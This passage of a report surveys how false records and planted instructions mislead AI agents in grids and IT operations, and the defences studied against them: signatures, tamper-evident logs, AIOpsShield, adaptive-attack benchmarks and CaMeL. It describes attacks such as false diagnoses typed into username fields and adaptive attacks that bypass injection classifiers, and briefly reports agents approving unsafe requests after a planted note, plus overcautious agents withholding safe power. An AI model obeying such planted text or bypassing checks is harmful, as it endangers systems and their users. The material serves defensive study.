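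Xia then put three language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in the agent's place. Their tools labelled where each value came from and let them read the independent meters. A simple script that trusted the estimate went ahead with every unsafe request under attack. Even without any enforced check, the models read the independent meters in 89% to 100% of episodes, and none of the 174 unsafe requests under attack ended with the voltage too high.

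Agents checked far less often in the e-commerce tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues. The labels and the ready-made second source may explain much of the difference, although the tasks and most of the models also differed.

The agents checked less reliably when a request came with a planted note that verification was not required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. Applying the independent check to the agents' decisions blocked all three approvals. The agents' caution also meant that they released only 68% to 76% of the solar power they could safely have released.

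In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the independent check as a tool. Haiku chose to do so in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in 100%, and making the check compulsory did not reduce violations. Nearly all the remaining violations came from errors in the grid's records of which of the three electrical phases an installation used. The check relied on the same records to read its meters, so its evidence was not independent of those errors.

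### How far the simulations carry over

Xia deliberately made the test hard by choosing requests that would all bring the voltage close to the limit. The 95% is the share of these difficult cases that an informed attacker could get past the usual check, so it does not measure how often ordinary requests would go wrong. The study covers models from one company and snapshots of one grid, rather than its behavior over time.

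Untargeted false values seem to do much less harm than targeted ones. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated a chain of three agents that forecast demand, estimated the grid's state and controlled its equipment, and inserted errors such as wrong units and outdated values. Of 257 episodes with errors in the first two agents, only three (1.2%) led to an unsafe action, though an attacker would look for the few errors that do. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the last agent's output, which no later agent could absorb.

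Other simulations examine how quickly false data could do harm. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) calculated, for two standard test grids, the most damaging false data that would stay below a detector's limit. An attacker with access to measurements from across the grid could push its frequency off by 0.5 Hz in less than half the time needed by one who could reach only the system that balances the generators. The researchers validated the model's reference behaviour on a testbed with real hardware, which supports the physics but does not show that anyone could obtain that much access.

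Forged messages can also mislead a team of agents running a plant. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control room, in which between 8.7% and 12.1% of attack sessions ended with the loss of a critical safety function, depending on the model.

A defence that works on a snapshot of data may also be too slow for a real control loop. Xia notes that an on-demand reading from the utility's meters takes minutes. That is fast enough for a decision about solar power, but a protection system that has 3 milliseconds to act cannot wait for confirmation.

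## What can signatures and tamper-evident logs guarantee?

Authentication would not have stopped Stuxnet. In any pipeline, cryptography can show which machine sent a record and whether anyone has since changed it or rewritten a log, but not whether the record was true to begin with.

### Proving who sent a record

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender calculates from a message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and compares the tags. If an attacker changes a stock level from 2,000 to 20 in transit, the tags no longer match, and the attacker cannot calculate a new one without the key. But the receiver can also create valid tags, so a MAC cannot settle a later dispute about which of them wrote the message.

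A digital signature avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. An auditor can check a signed record years later, even if it has passed through untrusted machines. The auditor also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate states the name the key belongs to and is signed by an organisation the auditor already trusts.

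TLS uses certificates to protect a connection. Normally only the website proves its identity to the browser. In mutual TLS, the program making the request also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the private key. TLS protects data only in transit, so a collector that stores a log line received this way has no proof of who sent it to show a third party.

| Protection | What it proves | Who can check it |
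|---|---|---|
| MAC | Somebody with the shared key made this message | Anyone who holds the shared key |
| Digital signature | Somebody with the private key signed this message | Anyone who has the public key |
| Mutual TLS | Each machine holds the private key for its certificate | The two machines, while they are connected |

These guarantees depend on keeping the keys secret. Windows accepted some of Stuxnet's components because they had valid signatures, made with keys apparently stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

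Many agents use weaker credentials, either API keys or bearer tokens, which are pieces of text that give access to whoever presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents' identities, warns that neither proves who is calling, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A safer kind of token works only if the caller also proves that it holds a private key.

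### Stopping replays

A signature stays valid when a message is copied, so a captured order for 2,480 units would pass the check again if someone resent it. To prevent this, the sender signs the time and a nonce (a number it uses only once) along with the order.

Suppose the receiver rejects messages more than 30 seconds old and stores every nonce from the last 30 seconds. It will reject a copy that arrives after ten seconds because the nonce is already stored, and one that arrives after ten minutes because it is too old. The attacker cannot change the time or the nonce without invalidating the signature. The time limit also means the receiver doesn't have to store every nonce forever, but it depends on an accurate clock. An attacker who can set the receiver's clock back can make an old message look new. A receiver without a reliable clock can instead send a fresh random number and require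 the sender to sign it along with the reading.

These checks stop a copied message, but not a new message that repeats the same job. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents that retry a task or resume it after a crash. Each attempt gets a fresh single-use token, so one approval from the user can lead to several purchases. The remedy was a permanent count of how often each approval had been used.

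Some repeated messages are legitimate. An agent may deliver the same notification more than once, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide to a protocol for messages between agents. The receiving program therefore has to recognise repeats so that it doesn't act on the same notification twice.

### A log with four entries

In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry also covers the hash before it:

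h_i = H(h_(i-1), m_i)

Here m_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash and H is the hash function. Suppose the web shop logs the number of failed logins each minute, and the first four counts are 3, 40, 2 and 5. An attacker guessing passwords caused the 40, and later breaks into the log server and changes that count to 4.

To keep the arithmetic short, let H multiply the previous hash by 37, add 11 times the new entry and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from h_0 = 1. The first hash is 37 × 1 + 11 × 3 = 70. The second is 37 × 70 + 11 × 40 = 3,030, which leaves 030.

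| Entry | Original count | Original hash | Count after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 070 | 3 | 070 |
| 2 | 40 | 030 | 4 | 634 |
| 3 | 2 | 132 | 2 | 480 |
| 4 | 5 | 939 | 5 | 815 |

A program that checks the log calculates 634 for entry 2 but finds 030 stored there. If the intruder replaces 030 with 634, the mismatch moves to entry 3, and so on to the end of the log.

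This simplified function is easy to cheat, because a count of 1,040 in entry 2 would also give 030. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody is known to have found two inputs with the same hash.

### What the chain misses

An intruder who can write to the whole log can replace all the later hashes. The hash function is public, so they can compute and store 634, 480 and 815, which makes the chain consistent again. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without entries 3 and 4.

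Adding a MAC or signature to each hash prevents an intruder who lacks the key from forging entries, but the machine that records the log usually holds the key. That machine can limit the damage by deriving a new key after every entry and destroying the old one. Someone who takes over the machine at noon then cannot forge MACs or signatures for the morning's entries. An owner who kept a copy of the first key still can.

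Checkpoints can also expose tampering by the log's owner. A checkpoint gives the number of entries in the log and the latest hash, and the company stores it somewhere the recorder cannot change, such as a public log or another organisation's server. If the shop published "4 entries, 939", the rebuilt chain fails the check because it ends in 815, and the shortened chain fails because it has only two entries. Entries added since the last checkpoint remain unprotected, so hourly checkpoints leave an intruder up to an hour to alter the newest ones. A dishonest recorder could also show different checkpoints to different readers, who would notice only if they compared them.

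Shah and Kathrotia describe the Agent Flight Recorder, which applies these methods to agents. It chains records of an agent's actions and can publish checkpoints on a public ledger. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, as well as competing versions of the log. It added about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds per action, a very small delay compared with a language model's response time.

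The Agent Flight Recorder also groups its records into Merkle trees, which repeatedly combine hashes in pairs until one hash remains. An auditor can confirm that an entry is among a million others by checking about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

Shah and Kathrotia assume that the operator of their chained log does not rewrite the store. Such a log may be enough for a company investigating its own agents. To convince a customer or a court, the company would need checkpoints outside its control.

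### Signed files and compromised build systems

A signature on a configuration file lets each machine reject a version edited without the signing key. But an old file still has a valid signature, so an attacker could restore last year's version with its weaker limit on failed logins. To prevent this, the signed content needs a version number and an expiry date, and the machine must refuse to go back to a lower version.

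Sigstore, an open-source project, reduces the risk that somebody steals a signing key. A developer or an automated build system logs in through an existing identity provider and receives a certificate valid for only a few minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where the account owner can look for signatures they did not make.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for documenting how a company built a piece of software. The build system signs a provenance statement that lists the version of the source code, the build system and the hash of the finished file. A customer can then refuse a package that came from an unexpected repository.

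Neither signatures nor tamper-evident logs protect customers if an intruder controls the build system. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, malware on a build machine replaced a source file while the company was compiling its Orion software. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. The signature correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it after signing.

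The stricter SLSA levels require the build system to isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the build steps. An intruder who controls the whole platform could still sign false provenance. A stronger check is for a second organisation to build the same source code on separate machines and compare the hashes, which works only if the build gives identical results every time. This would expose a swapped file like the one at SolarWinds, but not the wiping instructions in Amazon Q, because the hacker had put those in the source code.

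### What MCP specifies and what servers do

The rules for connecting agents to tools mostly concern access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision of the MCP specification, makes authorisation optional. For servers on the web, it describes a system based on OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. The agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. A malicious server therefore cannot use a token it receives to access another server.

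These rules do not require a server to sign its tool descriptions or results. A server could still change a description after the user approved it, as in Invariant Labs' rug pull, and deliver the new text over a properly authorised connection.

In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six improvements to authorisation in the July revision and notes that none is a fundamentally new concept. For example, when a response names the authorisation server that sent it, the agent's software must now check that name. On the day of the release, Anthropic wrote in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that support was still rolling out across its products.

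Many servers lack even the older protections. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found about 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. Some of these may offer only public information, in which case open access does little harm. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. These were the ones they could test, so the result may not hold for the others. The study came out in May, before the revision, but a new specification helps only where operators implement it correctly.

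### Signed agent cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for agents from different organisations. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), Google introduced it in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. Each agent publishes a card, a file that lists its skills, the web address for requests and the credentials it accepts.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires encrypted connections in production, but it lets providers choose whether to sign their cards and only recommends that clients verify the signatures. An unsigned card still conforms to the specification, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out. The signature covers only the card, so later messages between the agents depend on the encrypted connection and on credentials such as access tokens for their security.

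A valid signature can belong to the wrong party. The signature block may include a web address where the client can fetch the public key. An attacker could copy a trusted company's card, change the address where requests are sent, sign the result with their own key and link to that key. A client that fetches the key from that link without any other check will accept the card. The specification also allows clients to keep their own list of trusted keys, which would prevent this. Ghumare advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

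Software for signing and verifying cards already exists. Ghumare notes that the official Python and JavaScript kits can do both. AG2's *card signing* documentation describes a client that also checks cards from registries and local caches, and a Sigstore library signs cards and attaches SLSA provenance. Nobody appears to have published a count of signed cards or of clients that verify them, so it is unclear how many organisations use these features. A draft proposal at the IETF, which develops internet standards, would let an agent prove that it holds the private key for its card.

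### Identity standards at NIST

NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. They ask how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to link each action to the person who authorised it. The first phase would cover agents inside companies, but not external agents from untrusted sources.

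The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, run by NIST's cybersecurity centre (the NCCoE), still lists its status as soliciting comments. However, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens, which agents and other software use.

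The OpenID Foundation (2026) warns that when an agent logs in with a person's credentials, no audit log can distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. A hash chain would not help, because it would preserve entries that attribute the agent's actions to the person. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that US government agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

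### A valid signature on a false record

Suppose the web shop adopts all these protections, and an attacker types a false diagnosis into the username field, as in AIOpsDoom. The login program copies the text into a log entry, adds the time and a nonce, signs the entry and sends it over mutual TLS. The collector adds it to the hash chain and publishes a checkpoint.

Every check on the login record correctly passes, because somebody did type the text in the username field. The signature identifies the login program as the recorder, but the text came from a stranger. A firewall's log of blocked requests can preserve an attacker's words just as reliably.

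Agent cards have the same weakness. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) notes that a legitimate, correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims about an agent's abilities, or instructions meant to influence the agent that reads it.

Signatures can also make an unverified claim look official. In the payment provider example, the support agent could sign its ticket, which would prove to the operations agent that the support agent had sent the request. The signature would not show that the claim began with an unknown visitor. For the operations agent to see that, the ticket would have to include the earlier records.

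*PCM* (2026) proposes a message format that does this. An agent attaches log records as evidence for each claim, with proof that they belong to the log. A separate program holds the signing keys, so the agent cannot sign anything. That program also labels each tool result as reported by the agent or by the system that ran the tool. If an agent invented a test log, the program would label it as the agent's own report, and a pipeline could refuse to release code on that basis. The label would not help the purchasing agent, because the system that called the stock API would correctly report that the API had returned 20.

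The label also has to come from outside the text it describes. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of a simple provenance check that relied on a statement of origin inside the tool's output. One planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to the call that produced it fixed the flaw.

Reliable records are more useful for finding out what went wrong. Shah and Kathrotia introduced faults, such as planted instructions and reused approvals, into 120 agent runs. Their full records identified the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. They designed both the records and the faults, so real incidents would probably be harder to trace.

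An investigator could use such records to trace a harmful downgrade to the text in the username field, but only after the agent had made the change. To prevent the change, the agent's software would need to distinguish the parts of an entry that outsiders can write, and a signature on the whole entry does not identify those parts.

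## Can false records be caught before an agent acts on them?

A company can keep most text written by outsiders away from an operations agent, because it can find out in advance which parts of a log entry outsiders can fill in. False numbers and false reports in a genuine format are harder to catch. Detectors that judge a record by its content also do badly against attackers who know how the detectors work.

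### Replacing visitors' text

AIOpsShield, which Pasquini and colleagues built to defend against their own attack, relies on the fact that an application writes its telemetry in a limited number of formats. The application's owner can list these formats in advance, and software can split each one into its parts. The text that visitors supply seldom helps to explain a fault, so the agent can usually do without it.

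Setup takes place before the company switches on the agent:

1. AIOpsDoom's crawler lists the site's entry points, and engineers add any that it missed.
2. AIOpsDoom sends its usual failing requests, with a unique marker in place of an attacker's text.
3. AIOpsShield searches the resulting logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including re-encoded copies. Wherever the marker turns up, an outsider can write.
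4. For each kind of record that contains the marker, AIOpsShield creates a template that separates the fields and labels the untrusted ones. Ordinary code does this for strictly structured data. For looser log lines, a language model writes a matching pattern from five copies of the entry filled with random characters, and tries again if the pattern fails on any of them.

Attackers cannot mislead that language model with planted text, because the records it sees at this stage contain only the company's own test input.

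Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield checks each record before the agent reads it. Suppose an attacker has typed a false diagnosis as a username, and the application logs that no such user exists. The template keeps the time and the error code but replaces the username with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see when one name has caused 50 errors. Engineers can still read the original entry in storage.

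### What the tests covered

Setting up AIOpsShield produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the astronomy shop and 12 for the hotel service. When the team repeated its attacks, AIOpsShield replaced every planted text before it reached the agent.

The test favoured AIOpsShield, because its setup had used the attack's own tools and had already found where the attacker's text would arrive. The result shows that the replacement works, but the test did not measure how often a different attacker would find an entry point that setup had missed. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage in finding entry points, because the defender can read the application's source code and the attacker usually cannot.

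AIOpsShield changes only the records that match a template, so records from a missed entry point can pass through unchanged. An application update that adds a new error message could open such a gap until somebody repeats the setup. The team also warns that the patterns may not be correct for every input and recommends that a person check them. It notes that some applications may produce records with too little structure for any template.

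AIOpsShield does not protect against an attacker who can reach the agent by another route, such as a malicious tool or a compromised software supplier. It also does not correct false values in fields it treats as trusted, such as a number in the wrong unit.

### What does diagnosis lose?

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether the agent could still do its job with AIOpsShield by running it three times on each of 12 tasks involving real faults. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

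That one-run difference could easily be chance, but the test could not have detected much harm. The agent failed every run of five tasks even without AIOpsShield, so AIOpsShield could not have made those results worse. The 12 tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured network port and a missing database user, and an engineer could diagnose either without knowing what visitors had typed.

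Other faults depend on that text. If a shop's search page crashes whenever a customer types an apostrophe, the agent would see different labels and no apostrophes. If a page fails only in one version of a browser, the agent could tell from the labels that the failures had something in common, but not which browser to test. An engineer could look up the original entries, so the loss is greatest where nobody reviews the agent's work.

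Security investigations especially need the text that an attacker supplies. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) describe an agent that investigates visits to a decoy, a folder of fake files in Amazon's cloud that no employee has a reason to open. They group the fields in each log record by who determined their contents. The cloud provider determines the time, network address, access key, account, folder, action and error code. The visitor's software supplies the file name and a description of itself, and the provider copies both into the log word for word.

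Their system groups related events using only fields from the provider's side, so an attacker cannot hide a connection between events by choosing a clever file name. An attacker can still hide it by waiting, because the system starts a new group after 15 minutes without activity. In one of the team's ten test scenarios, a 20-minute pause made the system report a single intrusion as two. Fields from the provider can also mislead when they are accurate. For example, if a thief uses an employee's key, the log correctly shows the employee's account.

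Unlike AIOpsShield, this design keeps the visitor's text. The software would shorten it, neutralise special characters and place it in a marked region that the model's instructions describe as data. Code that links events would compare hashes of the text instead of reading it. Manivannan and Alharthi want a planted command to appear in the final report because they consider suppressing evidence a failure in itself.

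They have built only the grouping step, and none of their ten scenarios included a planted instruction. They propose testing whether such an instruction appears in the report, whether the model obeys it, and whether it triggers an unintended tool call.

The better choice depends on the agent's job. An agent that restarts servers rarely needs to read usernames, so a company loses little by hiding them, but an agent that investigates intrusions needs the evidence. That agent is safer if it cannot also change the system.

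### Do the metrics, traces and logs agree?

Neither design checks whether a record is true. One way to do so is to compare it with other records of the same event. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, propose a check of this kind:

accept if d(metrics, traces, logs) ≤ δ

Here d measures how far apart the three sources are, and δ is the largest disagreement the company will accept. The company sets δ using clean data, before anyone tests the check against attacks. Otherwise it could choose a value that happens to catch the test attacks but works badly on others.

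Suppose the web shop counts failed logins per minute in all three sources and defines d as the gap between the highest and lowest counts, divided by the highest. On clean data, d stays below 0.05, so the shop sets its limit at 0.05.

| Situation | Metrics | Traces | Logs | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal minute | 40 | 40 | 41 | 0.02 | Accept |
| An intruder adds 400 false log entries | 40 | 40 | 441 | 0.91 | Reject |
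| The login program reports every failure twice | 80 | 80 | 82 | 0.02 | Accept |
| An attacker makes 400 real login attempts that fail | 440 | 440 | 441 | 0.002 | Accept |

The check catches the intruder, who changed only one source, but misses the double counting because all three sources get their information from the same faulty program. Sources can also share a clock, a collector or an administrator's password, so one error or intruder could change them all in the same way. According to the survey, correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong, as happened with the power-grid meters when an attacker changed several together.

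In the last row, all three sources are correct. The errors in AIOpsDoom are also real, so the counts would match, but counting entries would not reveal that the diagnosis inside them is false.

The check can also raise false alarms. A server that crashes may stop sending traces while its logs continue, so the sources could disagree during a real outage, just when the company needs the agent. Bilal and colleagues therefore treat disagreement as a reason to seek confirmation or give the agent less freedom, not as proof of an attack. They propose the check but don't test it, so nobody yet knows how often it would catch a false record or interrupt a legitimate repair.

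### Looking for unusual records

An anomaly detector learns what normal records look like and flags those that differ. It can work with a single source, but it measures whether a record is unusual, not whether it is false. It would probably let the purchasing agent's false stock level through, and it should flag a genuine crash even though the record is accurate.

In AIOpsDoom, a correct alarm helps the attacker because it starts the agent. A company that uses anomaly detection as a defence should therefore send the alarms to something other than an agent that can make repairs.

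Most research on log anomalies assumes that the logs are trustworthy. *NLLog* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) turns each log line into a short sentence giving the component, event and severity, then uses a trained classifier to flag suspicious sessions. It assumes that an attacker can choose values such as file names but cannot tamper with the logging system. It also replaces many changeable values, including addresses and identifiers, with fixed labels before analysing a line. This helps it recognise similar events but may remove the field that holds the attacker's text.

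*Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares six detector configurations on two public collections of logs. It assumes that collection, timestamps and labels are trustworthy, and leaves injection and tampering to later work. High scores in such tests show that a detector can find faults in trustworthy logs, but not that it can detect false records.

Network traffic detectors have faced more tests against evasion. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML for Network Intrusion* (2026), researchers altered 15,000 attack records to look increasingly like normal traffic and left 15,000 harmless records unchanged. The two detectors tested caught fewer attacks as the changes grew, but their false alarm rates stayed at 0.57% and 0.81%. A company that tracked only false alarms would not notice that its detector was missing more attacks.

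The detector based on a language model did better than the conventional one on the disguised attacks, but 15.3 points worse on traffic from a different source. A company that looks at only one kind of test could therefore choose the wrong detector.

Simpler checks can catch some planted instructions in API responses. Zhang and colleagues, who described the poisoned library ratings, suggest looking for unexpected fields, wrong data types, oversized text and commands where a program should return data. For example, a sentence in a field that should hold "true" or "false" is an obvious warning. Zhang and colleagues report no tests of these checks. Like any schema check, the checks would accept a wrong number in the expected format.

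### When the attacker knows the defence

Injection classifiers learn to recognise planted instructions from examples of attacks and harmless text. The classifiers in the AIOpsDoom and LogJack tests missed nearly all the planted text, even though neither team appears to have tailored its attacks to a particular classifier, which would make them harder to detect.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes between non-adaptive and adaptive attackers. A non-adaptive attacker uses a fixed attack without knowing the defence. An adaptive attacker knows what the defence examines and how it decides, but not the internal numbers of its model, and designs the attack around that knowledge. Security engineers have long held that a defence should work even when the attacker knows its design, because designs rarely stay secret.

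*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The team used automated searches that revised an attack after each failure, and ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The table gives the automated results for seven defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
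|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and compares its actions | 95% |

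Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The Spotlighting result is also a reason for caution about Manivannan and Alharthi's design, because marking a region as data works only if the model treats the marked text as data. Their plan to compare only hashes of the text doesn't depend on the model's behavior, because ordinary code enforces it.

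The automated attacker had a large advantage against the classifiers because it saw each one's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. Somebody who plants text in a company's log would normally see neither, but could practise on a copy if the classifier is publicly available. Knowing the design also helped, raising the success rate of attacks on MELON from 76% to 95%. The contestants had less feedback than the automated search, but as a group they beat every defence in a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the search.

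Work from 2026 supports the main finding, although the size of the effect varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an evaluation by Zhan and co-authors in which adaptive attacks bypassed all eight defences against indirect prompt injection, each more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack on each defence with the best adaptive one. The average success rate was 41.8% for adaptive attacks and 21.7% for fixed ones on a small Qwen model, and adaptive attacks did 11.5 points better on a small Llama model. Defences that perform equally well against fixed attacks may therefore differ considerably against adaptive ones.

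*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of filtering is harder for an operations agent, because code can search for a known secret but has no complete list of harmful repairs. The same repair, such as downgrading a database, may be part of an attack or the right decision, depending on the circumstances.

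Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. But many of the texts that got past the classifiers did not look harmful, and the team concluded that a classifier could not catch them without flagging many more legitimate messages.

### Why a 99% detector raises mostly false alarms

Planted records are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms can swamp the real ones. Suppose a company's logs contain 1,000,000 entries, of which an attacker planted 10. A detector catches 99% of planted entries and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine ones:

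real alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The detector raises about 1,010 alarms, of which about 10, or roughly 1%, are for planted entries. At two minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 34 hours.

The assumed false alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic. The next table uses published rates instead and leaves the other assumptions unchanged. The detectors examined different things, such as sessions, network traffic and emails, so the table shows how the false alarm rate affects the results and is not a ranking of the detectors.

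| False alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | The example above | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.14% | NLLog, on a random sample of its data | 1,400 | 0.7% |
| 0.9% | NLLog, on the newest part of its data | 9,000 | 0.1% |
| 1.8% | A new intrusion detection system | 18,000 | 0.05% |
| 5% | The upper limit for classifiers in an email contest | 50,000 | 0.02% |

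The 1.8% comes from *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026), which compared a new system with three earlier ones that had rates of 8.4% to 11.2%. The 5% comes from *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest whose organisers told attackers how the defences worked.

Published accuracy figures can hide how many alarms would be false in real use, because test data usually contains far more attacks than real logs do. In the test on its newest data, 98.4% of NLLog's alarms were correct, but 37% of the sessions were anomalous. With the same error rates and only 10 anomalies in a million sessions, about 0.1% of the alarms would be correct.

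Automatically deleting every flagged entry would save the engineers' time, but it could also remove the evidence the agent needs to find a fault. Although the company would lose only about one genuine entry in a thousand, a disproportionate number of those would be error messages, which are more likely than routine ones to look suspicious.

Checking only the entries the agent is about to read reduces false alarms. Suppose the agent opens 500 entries from the minutes before an alert, and these include all 10 planted ones because the attacker caused the alert. The same detector would raise about 10 real alarms and, on average, 0.5 false ones, so engineers could take each alarm seriously. In ordinary incidents, about 39% of investigations with 500 genuine entries would still produce at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

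A second detector could also reduce the number of false alarms. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent of the first detector's, running the original 1,010 alarms through it would leave about 10 real ones and one false one. Two classifiers trained on similar examples are unlikely to be that independent, and Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when a defender combined several classifiers. A check on a different kind of evidence, such as whether an outsider could have written the field, has a better chance of catching what the first detector missed.

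## How can a pipeline be built so that false data does little harm?

Even a good detector misses some false records, so a careful designer assumes that an agent will sometimes accept one and limits what the agent can then do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, and recommend building agents for specific jobs.

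### Fewer permissions and fewer destinations

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. An operations agent that restarts crashed services needs to read logs and restart those services, but it doesn't need to install software. Without permission to install software, the agents in the AIOpsDoom tests could not have downgraded a database themselves, whatever they concluded from the logs.

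Some permissions let an agent do more than they appear to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of "find", a standard command for locating files, which can also run a program on every file it locates. They suggest replacing it with a tool that can only search. They also recommend running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only the tools and network connections the job needs.

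Software has to enforce these limits, because a model may not follow a written rule. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents' instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software.

Blocking the agent's machine from contacting any address not on a short list is a simple and powerful limit. The agent then can't download an attacker's program from an unlisted server or send stolen passwords to one. In Anthropic's hacking tests, such a block would have made the prompt's false claim true.

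Even with a network block, an agent can misuse the destinations it can still reach. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an agent that can only find and move files puts private ones on a public network drive. A network block also doesn't prevent harm inside the system, such as an agent shutting down servers that customers need.

### Separating reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what to do.

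| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the agent cannot react to them either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
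| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about their own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives | Change the values that the program handles |
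| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's original text before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier step, such as a database search |

A company might want an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to its accountants. If one model reads all the files and sends the email, an instruction planted in one file could make it send other files to an attacker. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file might be wrongly included, but it cannot change the recipient or affect the other files.

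### How CaMeL carries out a task

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model design with a written program and labels on data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. Suppose an engineer at the web shop asks an agent to restart the product database if it has stopped responding, and to email a summary of the errors to the engineer on call. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

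1. A planning model receives the request and a description of the tools, but not the logs. It writes a short program that reads the log, asks whether the database has stopped, restarts it if the answer is yes, and emails a summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the log.
3. The interpreter gives the log to a reading model that has no tools. This model returns a yes or no and a summary.
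4. The interpreter labels both results with their source and with who may see them. The labels also apply to anything the program later derives from those results.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies. For example, a policy might forbid sending email to an address that came from a log.

If an attacker plants an instruction in the log to downgrade the database, only the model that reads the log receives it. The program has no downgrade step, and nothing in the log can add one.

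The labels matter when an action has to use untrusted data. If the engineer had asked the agent to email the affected customer, the reading model would have to extract the customer's address from the log, and an attacker could supply a different one. The sequence of steps would be correct, but the policy would stop the email because the address came from an untrusted source.

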